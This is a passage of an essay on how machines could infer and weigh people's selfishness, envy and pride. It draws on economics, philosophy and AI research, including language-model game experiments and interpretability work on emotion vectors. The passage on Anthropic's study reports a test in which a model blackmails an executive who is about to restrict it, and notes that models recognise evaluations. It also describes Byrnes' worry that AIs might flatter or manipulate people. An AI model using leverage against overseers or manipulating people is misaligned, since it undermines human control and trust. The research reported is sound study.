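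Russell replied on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game and was so irrational that he kept playing the best move he could find. But if a player resigned whenever he could give checkmate in one move, saying that he really wanted to win would make the word "preference" meaningless. Russell would have machines assume "minimal rationality", which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. For example, a machine could infer that someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. It could then use what it learns from easy cases to interpret harder ones. Lee Sedol made losing moves against the Go program AlphaGo because he couldn't find winning ones, so a machine shouldn't infer that he wanted to lose.

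This answers the silly explanations well, but it does so by adding an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Russell doubted that he and Armstrong radically disagreed.

It helps less with Ana, because her choice doesn't involve difficult calculations as chess does. She can see what reporting the error would do for Ben, but she might still hide it in a panic and wish an hour later that she hadn't. If she panics every time, a machine built to allow only for random mistakes will infer that she doesn't care about him. Some researchers have built programs that infer a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, at the same time as the person's preferences, but somebody still has to specify which biases to look for.

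### Other evidence

A machine can learn more by comparing what Ana does when other people are watching with what she does when they are not. If she reports errors that her colleagues will hear about and hides the rest, her C and k may be the same in both cases, and the difference shows how much she values her colleagues' good opinion, the motive that Bénabou and Tirole modelled. But once Ana knows that the machine records everything, it can't observe how she acts when she thinks no one is watching.

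The machine can also vary what is at stake, since Russell noted that pride and envy attach mostly to visible things. If Ana would give up 3 points to help Ben through a private illness but not to help him win a promotion worth as much to him, rivalry is a likely explanation. This inference assumes she cares equally about his health and his career.

Russell also counts speech as behaviour, and so as evidence of preferences, though Ana could easily say she is worried about Ben even if she isn't. Questionnaires can be more informative. Ferraz and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Hilbig and Thielmann compared people's play in the ultimatum game with their scores on the D-Factor, which measures readiness to put oneself first at others' expense. High scorers were, as expected, less likely to propose an even split, but they were also more willing to accept an 80:20 split that favoured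 the other player. A machine that observed only the acceptance might have inferred that they were easy-going.

Ana's reaction afterwards is evidence too. If Ben loses his job and Ana is miserable, she probably cared about him. People routinely infer someone's other mental states from her emotions, and *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) reviews attempts to model how they do it.

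The ratio is a problem here too. If the machine records only how pleased or upset Ana is overall, it measures her total utility, in which her concern for Ben and her pleasure at his fall have already partly cancelled out. It has to distinguish between feelings such as guilt and gloating.

### Predicting pride on a game show

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a model that combines most of this evidence. They used the last round of the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. A player who cared only about money would have no reason to split, but contestants split about half the time.

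The model imitates a viewer who sees a player's choice and predicts how he will feel when the result comes out. It begins with inverse planning, which means working backwards from the choice to the motives that probably produced it. To do this, the model simulates players who care in varying degrees about money, about not ending up ahead and about not ending up behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Each has some belief about what the other player will do. The simulated players also care about their reputations, so before choosing, each considers what an observer would conclude about his motives from either choice.

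Human observers who saw a single choice drew similar conclusions. They judged that a player who stole cared more about money and about looking like a strong competitor than one who split, and cared less about not taking advantage of the other player.

Next, the model uses the player's inferred wants and expectations to calculate how much he got of what he wanted, how far this differed from what he expected, and what would have happened if he or the other player had chosen differently. Finally, it converts these quantities into 20 emotions, including pride, envy and guilt. The model learned which quantities went with which emotion from the answers of 554 people, who predicted how players would feel in games with pots from $2 to $207,365.

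The test used 1,512 new observers and 20 players, and each player had a photograph and a short description, such as a doctor volunteering abroad. The model's predictions agreed with the observers' at 0.854, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers stopped it from inferring motives from the player's choice, agreement fell to 0.762, and predictions of pride and envy were among those that got noticeably worse. A version in which players cared only about money scored 0.663 and largely failed to predict envy and guilt. Observers expected a player who split and took half the pot to feel about as much joy as one who stole and took all of it, which a model based on money alone can't explain.

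The full model was less accurate when predicting how observers would distinguish between players in the same situation. Its agreement with the observers was 0.439, although the simpler versions reached only 0.089 and 0.116, and the observers often disagreed with each other.

Houlihan and colleagues modelled what people expect others to feel, and did not check whether the players felt it. Some of those expectations are stereotypes. Observers thought a software engineer was more anxious to avoid being exploited than a city councilman who had made the same choice, so the model predicted that the engineer would feel more envy if the other player stole. An employer who used such a system on Ana might learn mainly what strangers think of people in her job.

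The model's motives also leave out comparative pride, because a player can dislike being ahead or not mind it, but can't enjoy it. Pride appears only at the end, as a word that observers rated, and that word covers both pride in having been fair and pride in having won.

### How well language models predict selfishness

A language model can predict what a person will do without estimating the coefficients. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted those people's choices better than models that psychologists had designed for the particular task. It also did well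 on several kinds of experiment absent from its training, including economic games and moral decisions.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces human choices must share the mechanisms behind them. This objection is clearly right in Ana's case because, by the ratio argument, even predicting her choices perfectly in one setting would not tell us how envious or proud she is.

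*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives another reason for caution. With suitable training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments. Larger models did better on unfamiliar material. An office where Ana may get a colleague dismissed is unfamiliar material, so Centaur's best-known result is a poor guide to how well it would do there.

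Centaur was trained on people's actual choices, but ordinary chat assistants rely mostly on what they learned from text and later training. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) tested how selfish these assistants predict people will be. They gave three chatbots the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries and asked how a thousand people would choose. They used the dictator game because fear of refusal plays no part in it. Only GPT-4 could do the task properly.

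GPT-4 overestimated how much people would give away in the 94 ordinary dictator games. It predicted an average of 42.4 per cent of the money, but people gave 30.6 per cent. It correctly predicted clusters of people who keep everything, split evenly or give everything away, but got the sizes of those clusters wrong.

| | Actual share of people | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
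| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 also overestimated people's generosity in other versions of the dictator game. When dictators could also take money from the other player, they took some on average, whereas GPT-4 predicted that they would give. In another set of experiments, dictators had to give everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed. Five per cent of people chose the generous option when it was to "boost" the other player, and 29 per cent did when the selfish option was to "steal". GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would make people more generous, but its figures were 36.8 and 55 per cent, respectively.

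The published version of the research, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (2025), found the same bias in GPT-4o. The bias may come from the text the models learned from, or from the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, if they prefer answers that are nice about human nature. Capraro and colleagues couldn't tell which. Both models are old now, and newer ones may be more or less optimistic.

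A machine that starts with a high probability that Ana cares about Ben will misread her. In the earlier example, the machine started at 50 per cent and dropped to 28 per cent after she hid her error. If it had started at 80 per cent, it would have ended at 61 per cent, still rating it more likely than not that she cared.

Language models also seem to overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of real decisions. They found that the models' errors resemble those of people, who also expect others to act more rationally than they really do.

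A machine can overestimate both generosity and rationality, because generosity concerns what people want and rationality concerns how well they pursue it. In Ana's case, the two overestimates have opposite effects. A machine that overestimates her generosity will need more evidence to conclude that she hid the error out of indifference. If it also overestimates her rationality, it will need more evidence to conclude that she panicked, which makes indifference look more likely.

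A newer approach describes the person to a language model before it makes a prediction. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, told GPT-4.1 that it was, for example, a player with altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5. They then searched for the descriptions that made its choices most like those of 78,657 real players in ten roles from classic economic games. Without a description, GPT-4.1 made the same one or two choices nearly every time. With mixtures of descriptions, the spread of its choices came close to that of the human players in most of the games.

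To test whether a description carried over to new situations, they fitted one to each person's choices in several games and used it to predict that person's choice in another. The errors were 1.11 times those of a conventional statistical model trained on other people's choices in the game being predicted. Using a randomly selected person's choice as the prediction gave errors 1.43 times those of the conventional model. The descriptions therefore reduced the error of a random guess by slightly more than a fifth. That figure overstates the method's accuracy because it uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game. Most of the data came from classrooms, often with no money at stake.

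Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were the three traits that together matched behaviour best across all ten roles. Altruism and fairness may still matter to people, because, as Jackson and colleagues warn, a good fit doesn't establish what motivates anybody. In the dictator game, where motives towards others matter most, fairness was the single trait that matched behaviour best. For 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, no description brought the average error within 10 per cent of the range of possible choices. The study's five traits didn't include envy or pride, so it can't show whether adding them would have helped.

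## Must a machine have a self, or feel pride, to understand them?

With enough data, a program that estimates Ana's C or her β might judge selfishness and pride correctly without the personal experience her colleagues have. They know what it is like to hide a mistake, and some of them have enjoyed a rival's bad week. The program has done neither, and it has nothing to gain or lose from its estimates.

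The argument that a machine must have a self and feel pride to understand them is roughly as follows. To recognise selfishness, one has to grasp how much a person's own job or reputation matters to her, and people grasp this because their own jobs and reputations matter to them. Someone who has never felt pride knows only the word and the behaviour that tends to go with it. A machine has no interests or feelings, so the 3 points that Ana would lose by reporting her error are just a number to it, and it will excuse her too easily or not enough.

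The argument is most convincing about what pride feels like, since a machine that feels nothing can't know that, almost by definition. But it might still predict that Ana will hide her error, or judge that she gave Ben too little weight, unless feeling pride is the only way to get those answers right. Whether it is depends on how minds understand other minds, which philosophers and psychologists have argued about for decades.

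### Theory and simulation

According to the theory theory, people understand each other by applying mostly unspoken knowledge of how beliefs, wants and feelings lead to action. An observer who knows that people fear losing their jobs, and that frightened people conceal things, can work out that an employee may hide an error, without being frightened himself. If this account is right, a machine needs only the same kind of knowledge to understand selfishness or pride.

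The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the rival account, simulation theory, in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later developed it. They held that an observer uses his own mind as a model of other people's. He imagines himself in Ana's position with her beliefs and wants, makes the decision as if it were his own without acting on it, and expects her to do what he decided. On this account, an observer who has never felt pride lacks some of what he needs to simulate a proud person.

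People seem to use themselves as models for others, because their own condition affects their answers. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Compared with people about to exercise, those who had just finished were more likely to say that thirst would trouble the hikers most. Someone applying a theory about hikers should give the same answer before and after a workout.

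But the same experiment shows how simulation goes wrong. A vain manager who judges Ana by imagining himself in her place may mostly attribute his own vanity to her. A machine with no pride has none to project, though it can have other biases, such as GPT-4's tendency to expect too much generosity.

Most researchers now think that people combine the two methods. Even simulation requires less than the argument assumes. The observer can simulate Ana without sharing her wants, as long as he can pretend to have them and his decision process accepts pretended wants. Similarly, the model of *Golden Balls* players simulated contestants who hated to fall behind, although the program had no money to lose.

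People born unable to feel pain provide an unusually direct test of whether understanding a feeling requires having had it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve of them. They rated the pain in written descriptions of injuries much as other people did, and they could recognise pain in faces. But when they watched videos of accidents that didn't show the victim's reaction, their ratings were lower and more varied than other people's, and those with less empathy gave lower ratings. The group was small and pride differs from pain, but the results suggest that a machine might understand Ana's feelings well when she describes them and underestimate them when she doesn't.

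### What psychopathy shows

Psychologists often study psychopathy to find out whether moral judgement requires emotion. People with this personality pattern have shallow emotions, feel little remorse, manipulate others, and often have an inflated opinion of themselves.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair told offenders in British secure hospitals stories about children who broke rules. Most people, including young children, think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting another child is wrong even then. The psychopathic offenders hardly made this distinction. Surprisingly, they treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the teacher said, and Blair suspected they wanted to make a good impression in the hope of release.

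Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in 2012. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them how many of the acts other people had judged to be wrong regardless of the rules, so calling everything wrong would no longer help. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts as well as those with low scores, although some components of the score did predict performance. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found only small relationships between psychopathy and moral judgement.

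Researchers also disagree about whether these offenders are unable to share other people's feelings or can but don't. Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand hurting or caressing another. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's in regions involved in experiencing such touch firsthand. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the person in the film felt, most of the difference disappeared.

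These findings make it doubtful that a person needs strong feelings for others to recognise a wrong. They are much weaker evidence about a machine without a self, because people with psychopathy have plenty of self-interest and often plenty of pride. They also show that recognising a wrong doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since someone may know that Ana is putting Ben at risk and not care.

### Language models and emotion tests

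Language models do well on tests of emotional understanding, although they have never had a childhood or a job they could lose. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests psychologists had designed for people. In two of the tests, the test taker identifies what a character in a short story is feeling. In the other three, the test taker identifies the best way to handle their own or someone else's emotion.

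Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies, and every model beat the human average on every test. In one test story, Robert watches his six-year-old daughter skate in her first show, his heart beats faster, and he wants to tell everyone around him about her. The test-taker has to name his two emotions, joy and pride.

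Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since three of the tests are available in full online. But the models averaged 86 per cent on the test of regulating one's own emotions, which is under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. When 467 people took both the old and new versions, the two were about equally difficult overall, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other.

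However, the correct answers come from experts and theories of emotion, so a high score means that a model agrees with psychologists about emotions. The stories also contain clues such as Robert's heartbeat. Ana is more likely to tell a chat assistant that the error "probably doesn't matter", and the assistant would have to guess whether she is ashamed. Schlegel and colleagues distinguish reasoning accurately about emotions from feeling with someone, and they tested only the reasoning.

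### Pride inside a language model

A model could pass these tests by matching phrases to answers, without any general idea of pride. To find out whether it has one, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026).

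The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, including "proud", "smug", "jealous" and "spiteful". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for the "proud" stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was a vector, or direction in the model's activations, that represents pride.

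The "proud" vector responds to more than the word. It was active when a user wrote that his son had graduated top of his class after years of struggling with learning disabilities, though the message didn't mention pride. In another conversation, a user wrote excitedly about getting to talk to an AI, and the vector was active mainly during the assistant's reply.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened some of the vectors to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to rate each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303.

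In another experiment, an AI assistant at a fictional company learned that the executive who was about to restrict it was having an affair. Strengthening "desperate" made the model blackmail him more often, and strengthening "calm" made it do so less often. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one too often recognised that it was being tested.

The model has representations of emotions that affect what it does. The clearest evidence is for desperation and calm, though, and nobody has shown that strengthening the "proud" vector would make a model hide its mistakes. That vector may also mix two kinds of pride, since a story about a proud character could be about a job well done or about beating a rival.

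The model uses the same vectors for its own character as for the user or for people in a story, with one set for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. This resembles simulation theory, in which one mechanism serves for oneself and for others, except that the model may have no self. Ana's pride can last for weeks and affect everything she does at work. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state like this in the model and didn't find convincing evidence of one, although it might exist in a form their methods would miss.

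Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything. The Luo Lab at Stanford University considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotion in biological brains from them. The study by Sofroniew and colleagues still undermines the claim that a system must feel pride before it can represent it. These experiments can't show whether any feeling accompanies the representation, since a model with feelings and a model without them could have the same vectors and behave the same way.

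### How models play

A machine may act selfishly even if it has no self. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that some models act selfishly in economic games, particularly when they reason before they answer.

Li and Shirado mainly used the common-pot game from the cooperation experiments with people, in which contributors get back only half of what they put in. Each of the four players had 100 points and had to contribute all of them or none. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

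They then compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times.

| Models (ordinary, reasoning) | Contributed to the pot: ordinary | Contributed to the pot: reasoning | Share given in dictator game: ordinary | Share given in dictator game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96% | 20% | 50% | 42% |
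| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23% | 0% | 49% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% | 41% | 32% |

Reasoning reduced giving in all four pairs, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed in the common-pot game, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning. "Greed" is also a harsh word for the dictator game results, because people in the dictator's role give 28 per cent on average, and even the model in the table that gave least gave about as much.

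The reasoning models weren't generally vindictive either. In one game, the model saw one player take points from another and could give up points of its own to punish the taker. GPT-4o did so 98 per cent of the time, and the reasoning model o1 only 59 per cent. The Gemini models followed the same pattern, but the results for DeepSeek and Claude varied from game to game.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the common-pot game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each, cooperation ended below 50 per cent.

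David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025. They had models play a repeated game of this kind in which players could also join an institution that punished free riders. Reasoning models such as o1 had great difficulty cooperating, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high. Both studies used models that are now old, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

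The title of Li and Shirado's paper comes from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, who found that in people, quick decisions were more generous than slow ones. The evidence for this weakened in 2017, when 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments and found essentially no effect of time pressure when they included all the participants.

### Selfish play without a self

The points could not be exchanged for anything, so o1 was no better off with 740 of them than with none. These results therefore don't show that a model discovers its own interests once it has time to think.

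A more mundane explanation is that the models treated the game as a problem to solve. Companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. In the common-pot game, the textbook answer for a player who plays only once and wants as many points as possible is to contribute nothing. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, although the instructions did not tell it to pursue its self-interest.

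Li and Shirado also suggest two explanations based on training. Ordinary models may give freely because human raters rewarded cooperative answers, and reasoning methods may carry over a competitive tendency from programs built to win at poker. Li and Shirado don't claim to have established either explanation. The first is plausible, but the second is less convincing because developers mostly use these methods for problems that have no opponent.

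A program with no well-being can't be selfish in the strict sense, but it can make every move a selfish player would make. This matters if the program controls money or negotiates for someone, because the other side loses just as much as it would against a selfish player. What this means for Ana is less clear, because she would be asking for advice, and Li and Shirado tested models as players. A model that keeps its own points might still tell her to report the error.

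### Should builders give machines pride?

A machine may be able to understand Ana without having a self or feeling pride, but it might still need something like pride to behave well. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has explored this idea for a hypothetical AGI that learns the way he thinks the human brain does. The AGI's builders would have to decide what to put in its reward function.

Byrnes starts from two human drives. One makes people feel good when others feel good and bad when others suffer. He thinks this drive alone could produce a machine that ruthlessly maximises pleasure, perhaps by putting everyone on a heroin drip whether or not they wanted it. The other drive makes it rewarding to be well thought of. People also imagine the approval of those they admire, including dead or fictional people, and so come to take pride in being honest or kind when nobody is watching. Byrnes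 hopes such pride would restrain the machine.

This is achievement pride, and it would favour reporting in Ana's case if she were proud of her honesty. But a drive for approval can be satisfied dishonestly. A machine that wanted people to admire it could flatter them or, if it became powerful enough, manipulate them into admiring it. Byrnes worries that people behave well partly because they might get caught, and that this risk would not restrain a machine far cleverer than everyone around it.

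Byrnes would prefer to fix this by starting with something other than approval. People who love wine for its own sake often come to admire other wine lovers and take pride in their own expertise. Similarly, a machine that hated being confused might come to admire those who see things clearly, and so take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes doesn't know how to build this and expects the plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse. The plan also relies on an unproven theory of human social drives. He would leave out some human traits, such as bloodlust and the pursuit of status.

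It may be hard to give a machine the good parts of pride without the rest. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. It also lists excessive concern for honour or status among the motives that could make conflict between AI systems worse. Since honesty earns less credit where everyone is honest, a machine that wanted people to admire its virtue could gain from making others look worse.

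A machine can become spiteful even if its designers leave out social drives. Suppose developers train many programs against each other and keep those that finish furthest ahead. A move that takes 1 point from a program and 3 from its rival makes the program more likely to be kept, so the training favours harming others. If the developers judged each program by its own score alone, that move would never help. Competitive training can thus create something like pride, the P in Russell's formula.

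The Center on Long-Term Risk describes other ways a program could become spiteful. A reputation for spite can be useful, because rivals give way to someone who seems willing to suffer to hurt them. A program that learns by imitating people may also copy their revenge. The researchers suggest rewarding programs for benefiting others, replacing contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filtering spiteful examples out of the training data. They aren't confident that these measures would work on a system whose goals had gone wrong in other ways.

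Language models have learned a lot about spite and jealousy from human writing. The training that turned Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a text predictor into an assistant reduced the activity of its "spiteful" vector, along with its "playful" and "enthusiastic" vectors. Removing the concept of spite altogether would be a mistake if the machine has to recognise when someone is acting spitefully.

Developers may not want to remove all willingness to harm others either. A machine that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit, and the Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour. It has not yet found a reliable way to distinguish a machine that punishes to prevent further harm from one that wants the offender to suffer.

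## How much weight should a machine give to selfish and proud wishes?

A machine that counts every point of well-being equally will favour reporting the error in Ana's case, because reporting it gives her and Ben 16 points between them, while hiding it gives them 14. But Ana would lose 3 points by reporting, and she might reasonably ask why Ben's gain of 5 should outweigh her loss.

### One's own good and everyone's

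The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick never found an answer that satisfied him. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that it is rational to pursue one's own greatest good, because each person is concerned with her own life in a way she isn't with anyone else's. He also held that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Both principles seemed self-evident to him, but they conflict whenever doing one's duty leaves one worse off. A God who rewarded virtue after death would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick didn't think he could prove that one existed. A machine built on his principles would therefore have one good reason to tell Ana to hide the error and another to tell her to report it, with no way to rank them.

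Bernard Williams attacked the impartial principle in 1973, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs work, and who hears of a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it and the research will go faster. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more quantity in the sum, to be given up whenever keeping them would lower the total. In a later essay he argued that such commitments give people their reason for going on living, so it is unreasonable to require people to give them up on those grounds.

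This defends the projects around which someone has built a life. It's doubtful that Ana's standing in the office is one of those.

Samuel Scheffler turned the thought into a rule that covers more ordinary interests. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he allowed each person to count her own interests M times as heavily as other people's. Ana may then keep quiet if 3M is at least 5, meaning M is at least about 1.67. Scheffler didn't give M a value. He meant the rule only as a permission, so Ana may report the error even if M is 10.

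Shelly Kagan soon pointed out that the rule seems to permit too much. If Ana may let Ben lose 5 points to save herself 3, she may apparently also take 5 points from him to gain 3, and few people would accept that. His objection is especially strong here because Ana made the error and would be hiding it from the person it endangers.

Impartialists can also accept much of what Williams wanted. People usually know their own needs best and work hardest at what they care about, so a world where everyone looks after her own life and family first will probably go better, even by impartial standards, than one where everyone tries to look after everybody. On this view partiality must be justified by the general good, and it usually is. Ana's silence isn't, because she knows what it would do to Ben and nobody else can prevent it.

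Williams would still have objected. He thought that a man who checks that morality permits him to save his drowning wife instead of a stranger, before saving her, has had "one thought too many". But a machine's designers can make a lot of progress without settling this, because both sides would leave people a good deal of room for their own projects and disagree mainly about why.

### Advising one person and deciding among many

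These arguments concern what Ana may do, but a machine deciding between her and Ben is not in her position. Suppose her firm asks a program, which has no job to lose, whether errors like hers should go into a log that the whole team can read. If Ana may count her own interests M times over, so may Ben. Giving both the same multiplier turns 3 against 5 into 3M against 5M, so the log is still the better choice.

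An adviser whom Ana consults is in a different position again, because people expect a lawyer or a doctor to put the client first. Ana could fairly complain if her adviser gave her interests no more weight than Ben's. But a lawyer may not forge a document for a client, however much it would help. A good adviser would tell Ana what she is likely to lose by each choice and help her report the error in the way that harms her least. He would also tell her plainly that hiding it puts Ben at risk.

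He also shouldn't assume that Ana wants him to serve only her own interests. If her C is 0.7 and she has no envy or pride, she prefers reporting by 13.3 to 12.8, so an adviser who thought only about protecting her job would get this wrong.

### Wishes that other people do worse

Someone who wants to keep a job at least wants something good for somebody. If Ana also enjoys Ben's troubles, the machine has to decide whether to count that enjoyment as a reason for anything.

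A selfish or proud wish would count if the machine added up utilities instead of well-being, since utility covers everything a person prefers. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He showed that if each person's preferences and society's preferences are consistent, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, gives a version for one robot that serves many people. If those people agree about how likely different futures are, any policy that can't be changed to help one of them without hurting another maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Neither result sets the weights or distinguishes a wish for a warm house from a wish to harm a neighbour.

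In Russell's formula, with C at 0.7 and k standing for envy and pride together, Ana's utility is (1 + k)w_A + (0.7 − k)w_B. Suppose Ben cares only about his own well-being. The total for the two of them is then:

(1 + k)w_A + (1.7 − k)w_B

This comes to 16.8 + 6k if Ana hides the error and 22.3 − 2k if she reports it.

| What the machine adds up | Hide | Report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being only | 14 | 16 | Report |
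| Utility, k = 0 | 16.8 | 22.3 | Report |
| Utility, k = 0.2 | 18.0 | 21.9 | Report |
| Utility, k = 0.8 | 21.6 | 20.7 | Hide |

The verdict changes only when k is above about 0.69, where Ana's envy and pride are strong enough to almost cancel her concern for Ben. If she didn't care about Ben at all, a k of just over 0.25 would be enough to change it.

The totals have odd features even when the verdict is right. Because Ana is fond of Ben, his well-being counts 1.7 times, so a machine that worked this way would do more for people with many friends than for people with none. Pride also makes the proud person's own well-being count for more. With a k of 0.5, each of Ana's points counts as 1.5. A machine that counts pride therefore rewards people for being proud or pretending to be.

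In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting people's wishes about what others should have, which he called "external preferences". He thought that counting them denies people an equal say, because how much someone gets then depends on how much others like or despise him.

Harsanyi would not count Ana's spite either. *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, however sincerely people hold them. He reasoned that utilitarians try to satisfy people's wishes out of goodwill, and goodwill towards Ana can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben. She remains a member of the moral community, but her wish for Ben to fail doesn't count. Harsanyi later proposed leaving out all preferences about other people, including kind ones, which returns the sums in Ana's case to 14 and 16.

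The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay. A society can count every wish and then rule out certain results, usually by giving people rights, or it can refuse to count certain wishes. Goodin defended the second approach, arguing that we take people's wishes seriously out of respect for the people who have them, and that a wish to degrade somebody is at odds with that respect. With rights alone, Ana's delight in beating Ben would also still count wherever the rules permitted more than one result. If two ways of assigning a promotion were equally fair, her wish to see him disappointed could determine which one was chosen.

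Russell's slides make a blunt proposal for machines: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". In *Human Compatible* he was more hesitant about pride and envy than about sadism. His hesitation is reasonable, because few people are sadists but nearly everyone compares themselves with others. A machine that gave comparison no weight would ignore much of what people want from their cars, schools and job titles.

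### How much pride is there to remove?

A machine can't subtract Ana's pride until it knows how much of her behaviour comes from pride. Her choices between points for herself and points for Ben reveal only the ratio (C − k)/(1 + k), so a woman with a C of 0.42 and no envy or pride (k = 0) looks the same as one with a C of 0.70 and a k of 0.20. With k set to zero for both, the first would hide the error and the second would report it. A machine that has seen only their choices must give both women the same advice, which will be wrong for one of them.

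A machine that decides between Ana and Ben has the same difficulty if it leaves out pride but still counts kindness. Suppose Ana's loss from reporting were 8 points instead of 3. If her C is 0.70, Ben's gain counts as 8.5, so the machine favours reporting. If her C is 0.42, it counts as only 7.1, so the machine favours hiding.

Adding up well-being alone may not avoid the problem. C and k drop out, but some of Ana's well-being may itself come from comparison. If 2 of the 10 points she gets by hiding the error are the pleasure of being better regarded than Ben, a strict machine would remove them and compare 12 with 16. It would need evidence about what she enjoys and why, such as how she reacts to Ben's bad luck or treats him when they aren't competing. It could easily make mistakes. Ana may want a good reputation because people with bad ones get fired, and a machine that treated this as vanity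 would discount an interest she is entitled to have.

### The case for keeping pride and envy

John Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important good a just society could secure for its members, because without it nothing seems worth doing. Many people get some of their self-respect from being better at something than those around them, and rivalry also makes people work.

Psychologists have evidence that envy can do this too. Lange and Protasi, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on the value of envy*, distinguish benign envy, which makes people try to match the person they envy, from malicious envy, which makes them want to bring that person down. Both are painful, but a tendency to one poorly predicts a tendency to the other. In the research they review, benign envy goes with better performance, and people prone to it do better academically and in sport. Some of this link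 may exist only because ambitious people are more prone to benign envy.

If malicious and benign envy really are separate, a machine could discount the first and leave the second alone. But some philosophers doubt that benign envy exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* sets out their argument. If Ana minds only that she lacks what Ben has, she is longing for it and doesn't envy him. If she minds the gap between them, his losing it would also relieve her, so some part of her must want him to lose it. If Ana is a "decent envier", she would never act on that wish and may not know she has it, but her pain and some of her ambition would tend to fade if Ben lost his advantage.

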